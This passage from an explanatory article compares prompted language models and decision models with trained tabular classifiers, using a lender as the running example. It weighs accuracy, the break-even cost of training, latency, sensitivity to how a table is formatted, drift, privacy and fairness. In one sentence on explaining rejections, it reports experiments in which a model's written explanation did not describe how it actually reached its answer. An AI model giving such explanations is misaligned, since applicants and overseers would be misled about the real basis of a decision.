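| Breast cancer | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Car | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| CDC | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

The largest gain was on Balance, where the task is to predict whether a scale tips left or right. The answer depends on weight multiplied by distance on each side, so a column with these products makes the task trivial. But older software that combines columns mechanically achieved most of this gain. The language model's advantage over the best of these older methods was never more than 0.010, and on several tables it was smaller than the variation between the three train-test splits.

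### Having the language model build the classifier

A language model can also design the classifier. Qiu and colleagues used one to build decision trees from a task description and two labelled examples per class. The trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight tables, against 64.6% for CatBoost trained on the same examples. Accuracy was almost the same for both methods on the tables about abalone and brain tumours. Several of the eight tables, including iris, are old and public, so the language model's memory of them may have raised the trees' accuracy.

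With more labels, a language model can write and run code that trains a conventional classifier. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) tested ten open-weight models on four tabular Kaggle competitions, with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. Each model ran five times on each task at each time limit. A run counted as successful only if it produced valid predictions that could be scored against hidden labels. Pinchuk concludes that such agents can quickly produce strong baselines. Average performance improved with more time, although the pattern was noisy for some models.

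*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent with ordinary automated tuning. The agent repeatedly edited a neural network's code, trained it, and kept any change that improved its score on held-out rows. After 50 rounds on each of four datasets, its results were 0.1% worse than those of ordinary tuning, at a cost of $20 to $50 per dataset. The agent kept returning to a narrow set of ideas, and testing one change at a time was an inefficient way to set numbers such as the learning rate.

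They then had Claude Opus 4.8 write alternative pieces of code for each part of the model, such as different ways to rescale the columns, and used an ordinary search program to choose the best combination for each dataset. This was 1.3% better than ordinary tuning on the same four datasets. The agent had to run only once per type of model, for about $10, and never saw the data.

Across 45 datasets, the average gain was 0.6%. LightGBM improved by about 2% on small and medium tables with numeric targets, but hardly changed on medium classification tables. RealMLP, a neural network whose settings its developers had already tuned on many datasets, got 0.8% worse on medium and large classification tables.

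With this approach, the lender mostly doesn't have to choose between prompting and training. The language model writes the training code, and boosted trees or another small model learns from the 1,000 loans and then scores new applicants without a language model. The lender still needs the labels and has to check the code for mistakes, such as test rows leaking into training.

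## Cost, speed and consistency in use

Most of the cost of a trained classifier comes before its first prediction, from collecting labels, preparing the table, training and testing the model, and connecting it to the software that will use it. Monitoring and occasional retraining add costs later. A lender gets labels almost free, because every loan ends in default or repayment, but it may have to wait a year or more for them. A hospital that needs doctors to review each case pays for every label. A prompted language model takes much less preparation, but the provider charges for each prediction, and predictions take longer than a classifier's.

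### The break-even volume

Training pays for itself once the savings per prediction add up to its fixed cost. If F is that fixed cost, and c_L and c_T are the costs of one prediction from the language model and the trained model, the break-even number of predictions is

N* = F / (c_L − c_T)

Published comparisons rarely report F, and Brown and colleagues say they left out the cost of building and maintaining the models. The following table assumes that F is $10,000, for a few weeks of an analyst's time with data that is already labeled, and that running the trained model costs $1 per million predictions. It also assumes a prompt of 400 tokens and an answer of five. The token prices are those listed in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), such as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna.

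| Model and prompt | Cost per million predictions | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $17 | 633 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $43 | 241 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $319 | 31 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $850 | 12 million |
| GPT-6 Luna with 64 labelled loans of 160 tokens each | $1,067 | 9 million |
| GPT-6 Sol with 500 tokens of reasoning | $5,850 | 1.7 million |

A card network with ten million payments a day would reach the break-even point for GPT-6 Luna in 24 days, while a lender with 1,000 applications a month would need about 20,000 years.

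For the lender, the cost of wrong predictions therefore matters far more than the cost of tokens. If a missed default costs $10,000, training the classifier pays for itself once it catches one default that the language model would have missed, provided it doesn't also reject more good borrowers.

More elaborate prompting changes the break-even point. The GPT-4o agents that Sanatizadeh and colleagues built cost $0.010 to $0.028 and took 9 to 31 seconds per prediction. At their average cost of $0.016, the break-even point is 625,000 predictions.

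Language-model prices also fall quickly, so a calculation at fixed prices overstates the case for training a classifier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) gives a more modest example from November, in which GPT-6 Luna cost $0.29 per 1,000 customer-service classifications, half as much as GPT-5.6 Luna, and was slightly more accurate (75.6% against 74.7%).

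If the volume stays the same and the price falls smoothly by a factor r each year, all future spending adds up to a finite amount:

total = yearly bill at today's price / ln r

A firm that makes 12 million predictions a year with GPT-6 Sol would pay $10,200 in the first year at today's price, about enough to cover training a classifier. If the price fell tenfold a year, the firm would pay about $4,400 in total, however long it continued. Even at the slowest rate cited, a factor of 3.23 a year, the total would be $8,700, so training would never pay for itself on token costs alone. The card network would still save money by training, because its total bill for GPT-6 Luna would be about $67,000 if the price fell tenfold a year. Falling prices reduce the bill only if the user switches to a cheaper model each time one appears and tests the prompt again. A firm that always moves to the strongest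 new model may not pay any less.

### Seven language models on three tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, price, speed and consistency together. In October 2026 they compared four decision models with three ordinary language models. The models classified 3,481 rows from ten public datasets, checked 2,000 claims against the tables they described, and looked for anomalies among 5,059 samples from 20 sources. For the anomalies, they also received summary statistics of normal samples. The scores below are in percent, and the last row shows the best conventional method trained on all the available rows:

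| Model | Rows, macro-F1 | Claims, accuracy | Anomalies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 52.1 | 89.7 | 74.6 |
| Clef | 58.4 | 85.0 | 74.7 |
| Kev-27B | 55.2 | 88.8 | 81.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 61.2 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.5 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.2 | 82.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.0 | 80.5 | 61.0 |
| Trained on all rows | 80.0 | – | 78.8 |

On row classification, LightGBM was 17.5 points ahead of the best language model, GPT-6 Luna. The original prompt was slightly unfavourable to the language models because it listed the column names once and then gave the values as an array. When each value was placed next to its column name, GPT-6 Luna scored 66.5, still 13.5 points behind LightGBM.

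The language models did better than the trained ones when labels were scarce. Zhang and colleagues put labelled rows in the prompt and trained eight conventional classifiers on exactly the same rows:

| Labelled rows | GPT-6 Luna | Kev-27B | Best trained classifier | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.9 | 59.0 | 55.2 | 51.5 |
| 16 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
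| As many as fit (30 to 681) | 69.3 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 |

At 64 rows, the best trained classifier matched Kev-27B, the strongest language model at that row count, and TabPFN-3.5 scored slightly higher than both. Plain logistic regression scored 69.2, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of eight methods. The 64-row figures are not strictly comparable with the rest of the table because they exclude one dataset with about 100 features, whose examples were too long for the prompt.

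In anomaly detection, by contrast, the prompted language model did better. Given as many normal samples as fitted in the prompt, Kev-27B reached an AUROC of 86.5, while the best of five conventional detectors reached 78.5 with the same samples and 78.8 with the full set of normal samples. The detectors had no labelled anomalies to learn from, just as a bank may have no confirmed cases of a new kind of fraud. A language model can use a column's meaning to judge which values would be strange.

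### Prices and delays in practice

A million anomaly detection decisions cost $16 with Jev, $37 with GPT-6 Luna Decisions and $68 with GPT-6 Luna. Across the three tasks, GPT-6 Luna cost 1.6 to 8 times as much per decision as Jev. Jev and GPT-6 Luna Decisions took 0.08 to 0.11 seconds per row or sample, compared with 0.73 to 1.62 seconds for GPT-6 Luna.

Part of this advantage comes from batching. In row classification, each request to a decision model contained 16 rows and one description of the task, while GPT-6 Luna received the description again with every row. Running GPT-6 Luna through the Decisions API made it 3.4 times cheaper on that task but did not change its cost on the claims, where each request contained one claim.

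Scoring one applicant also takes longer than the time per row in a batch. In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026), which tested traffic-signal control, Jev typically took 0.28 to 0.43 seconds per call. GPT-6 Luna typically took 1.4 to 1.8 seconds, and one call in 20 took longer than 2 to 2.8 seconds, depending on the scenario. Such delays matter for a card payment, where the customer is waiting at the till, but hardly at all for a loan application. LightGBM is much faster, needing about 0.02 seconds for 1,000 rows in the TabBioMed tests.

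Larger models cost far more. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran 9,852 items through each model. GPT-6 Sol cost $30.80 and took 2.1 seconds per call, while Jev cost $0.54 and took 0.27 seconds.

A firm that can wait for its answers, such as a lender that scores its existing customers overnight, may not need a decision model to get a low price. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) sent its questions to GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's Batch API, which returns answers later at a discount. On ten matched tasks, Luna's price per decision was 0.45 to 1.03 times Jev's.

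### The same row in a different format

Zhang and colleagues also sent every request again in rewritten forms that kept all the information the decision needed. They used 21 types of rewrite in total, such as reversing the answer options, shuffling the columns or writing the row as sentences. The table shows the percentage of row classifications that differed from the model's original answer:

| Model | Same request again | Options reversed | Columns reversed | At least one of six table rewrites |
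|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 33.8 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 22.7 | 19.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 | 26.8 | 15.1 | 35.5 |

For every model, about a third or more of the decisions changed under at least one rewrite of the table. GPT-6 Luna's 42.8% is hard to interpret because the model ran at a temperature of 1, and random variation alone changed 13.3% of its answers to repeated requests. The result for GPT-6 Luna Decisions is clearer because it always gave the same answer to an identical request, yet 39.6% of its decisions changed with the table's layout. Sending the same prompt twice would not reveal this sensitivity to layout.

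The order of the options affected Jev, Clef and Kev-27B much less than most of the other models. Clef's result is uninformative because its software sorts the options before passing them to the model. When GPT-6 Luna Decisions changed its answer after the order was reversed, it chose the option now listed first at least 92% of the time.

Jev is more sensitive to the names of the options than these results suggest. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) swapped the definitions attached to "yes" and "no" in text tasks. The swap changed 50% to 97% of Jev's decisions, depending on the dataset, so the words themselves influenced it more than their definitions did. Neutral option names almost removed the effect. A lender could name the options "A" and "B" and put the meaning in the descriptions.

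Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they go in both directions. Suppose a new column order changes the decisions for 150 of the lender's 1,000 applicants. If 75 correct decisions become wrong and 75 wrong ones become correct, accuracy stays the same. Reversing the columns changed 17.5% of Jev's classifications, but its macro-F1 only moved from 52.1 to 52.8.

The changes cancel out because they mostly affect borderline cases, where the model is right about as often as it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the decision models' flip rates match those expected if each rewrite shifted the log-odds by a small random amount. Lowering the log-odds by 0.3 changes the answer when the probability is 52%, since it falls to 45%, but not when it is 95%, since it falls only to 93%.

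Low-confidence decisions are therefore more likely to change with the table's format. In row classification, at least one table rewrite changed 77% to 81% of the decisions in the decision models' least confident quarter, but only 1% to 3% of those in the most confident quarter. For the ordinary language models, confidence was the share of ten repeated answers that agreed with the original. This share predicted changes less well than the probabilities from Jev, Clef and Kev-27B. For Qwen3.8-27B, 61% of the least confident quarter changed and 3% of the most confident quarter did. About a fifth of GPT-6 Luna's most confident decisions changed, as did a quarter of Llama's.

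Confidence was a much less reliable sign of errors. For between 11% and 23% of rows, the decision models gave the wrong classification in every table format, with average confidence between 0.67 and 0.82. Sending these rows again in another format doesn't expose the error, because the answer stays the same.

The lender must also measure confidence relative to its own threshold. Zhang and colleagues looked at the most probable answer, which in a yes-or-no question changes at 50%. If the lender rejects loans above a 10% risk, its borderline cases are near 10%, where the model appears about 90% confident. The same shift of 0.3 would raise a 9% risk to 12% and turn an acceptance into a rejection.

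When the decision models were asked again in four other formats about only the quarter of rows they were least confident on, they got 79% to 89% of the improvement that came from asking again about every row. But most of that improvement came from replacing the array format, and the best single format did about as well as combining formats. A lender with some labelled loans should therefore compare a few formats and use the best one for every applicant.

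### When the model or the world changes

A trained classifier avoids the formatting problem because software puts each value in a fixed position before the model uses it. The same application always gets the same score until the lender retrains the model.

However, retraining can change many decisions, especially with little data. Sanatizadeh and colleagues trained AutoGluon on five random subsamples of each table. On the intensive care table, the standard deviation of AUROC was 0.041 with 50 training rows. On the student depression table, it was 0.008 with 200 rows and 0.005 with 500. Their GPT-4o agents usually varied by less than 0.02 over five runs at a temperature of 0, but by 0.046 and 0.073 in the two worst cases.

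These figures are scores for whole test sets, so they don't show how many individual decisions changed. Two retrained classifiers with equal accuracy can disagree about many applicants, a problem called *predictive multiplicity*. Zhang and colleagues compare the effect of rewriting a table to predictive multiplicity. However, the lender decides when to retrain a classifier, and it can run the old and new versions on the same applications, examine the disagreements and keep the old version if necessary.

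The provider of a hosted language model has much of that control. Rafe and Das warn that such a model can change without notice, and that recording its version number cannot prevent this. The lender can check for changes by regularly sending the model the same set of past applications and comparing the individual answers. A small amount of disagreement is normal, since *JEV versus LLMs* found that GPT-6 Luna was not deterministic even at a temperature of 0.

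The relationship between features and outcomes can also change, which is called *drift*. If interest rates rise, borrowers with a given income and debt may default more often than similar borrowers did in the training data. A classifier will keep applying the old relationship until the lender retrains it. In the 2026 tests by Purucker and colleagues, tuned conventional models coped with drift better than the tabular foundation models then available.

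A prompted model isn't fitted to old loans, so it avoids that source of outdated predictions, but its information about the economy ends with its training text unless the prompt supplies newer facts. Its errors can also grow if the applicants change. The lender can detect that growth only by comparing predictions with later outcomes, so it will need labels for monitoring even if it never trains a classifier.

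### Keeping the data private

A hospital can run a trained classifier on its own computers, but prompting a hosted model means sending patient data to another company. Brown and colleagues point out that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, restricts such sharing unless the company is a covered organisation or has the required agreement with one. They used a HIPAA-compliant version of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service.

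The researchers also tested whether a hospital could send less detailed data, by grouping details such as age and race into broader categories or removing them. CatBoost's AUROC for predicting intensive care stayed between 0.892 and 0.894. GPT-4 with retrieved examples fell from 0.610 to 0.530 when these details were removed, but GPT-4 without examples hardly changed (0.602 to 0.601).

Brown and colleagues conclude that language models are more sensitive to the loss of detail. Their evidence is weak, because the test included only about 75 transfers to intensive care and the two versions of the prompt gave different results. Removing age and race doesn't make a record anonymous, because a rare combination of dates and measurements can still identify a patient.

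Another solution is to run an open-weight language model locally. The hospital then pays for the hardware even when it is idle, so the costs are more like those of a trained model. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, the open decision model OpenJev was 75.9% accurate, the same as OpenAI's hosted decision model, and typically took 1.2 seconds on one data-centre processor.

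### Explaining a rejection

Lenders often have to explain their decisions. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application has to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. These duties apply whichever kind of model the lender uses.

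A lender can inspect the calculation behind a boosted model's score. In the earlier example with two trees, missed payments added 1.00 to the new applicant's score and a low income added 1.32. Software can similarly divide a larger model's score among its features, although there is more than one way to do this when features interact.

A language model can write a much more readable explanation, but Garnelo and Czarnecki's 2026 experiments with Claude showed that the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Decision models return only probabilities, so they give no written reasons.

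Lenders must also avoid unlawful discrimination. Brown and colleagues compared error rates and rates of positive predictions between groups defined by race, sex and age. GPT-4 without examples was fairer than CatBoost in all 12 comparisons, but it predicted much worse. Even a model that flagged patients at random would treat every group alike, so a lender should compare fairness between models that predict about equally well.

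### What the charge per prediction buys

The main benefit of prompting is that it works immediately. Sanatizadeh and colleagues built agents that needed no training on a new table, and Brown and colleagues note that a language model is minimally functional with little tuning. A new lender can use one before any of its loans have ended.

A language model also adapts quickly when the task changes. If the lender starts asking applicants how long they have held their job, a prompted model can use the answer the same day, while a trained classifier needs past loans that include the new column. The same applies to new answer categories. Rafe and Das found that trained classifiers were the most accurate on nearly every task with labelled text, but they recommend a prompted model or a decision model when the set of answers changes faster than a classifier can be retrained.

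The lender can also pay for a language model only on difficult cases. Rafe and Das tested this by routing customer requests to one of 150 destinations. A small model trained on such requests routed those it could classify with high confidence, and the remaining 25% went to Jev. The combination cost $0.048 per 1,000 requests, clearly less than the $0.110 for Jev alone. It was 92.7% accurate, compared with 91.3% for Jev alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

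This works only if the second model is better on the cases that are difficult for the first. For a lender with 1,000 labelled loans, that is most likely when an application includes a loan officer's note that the trained classifier cannot process.
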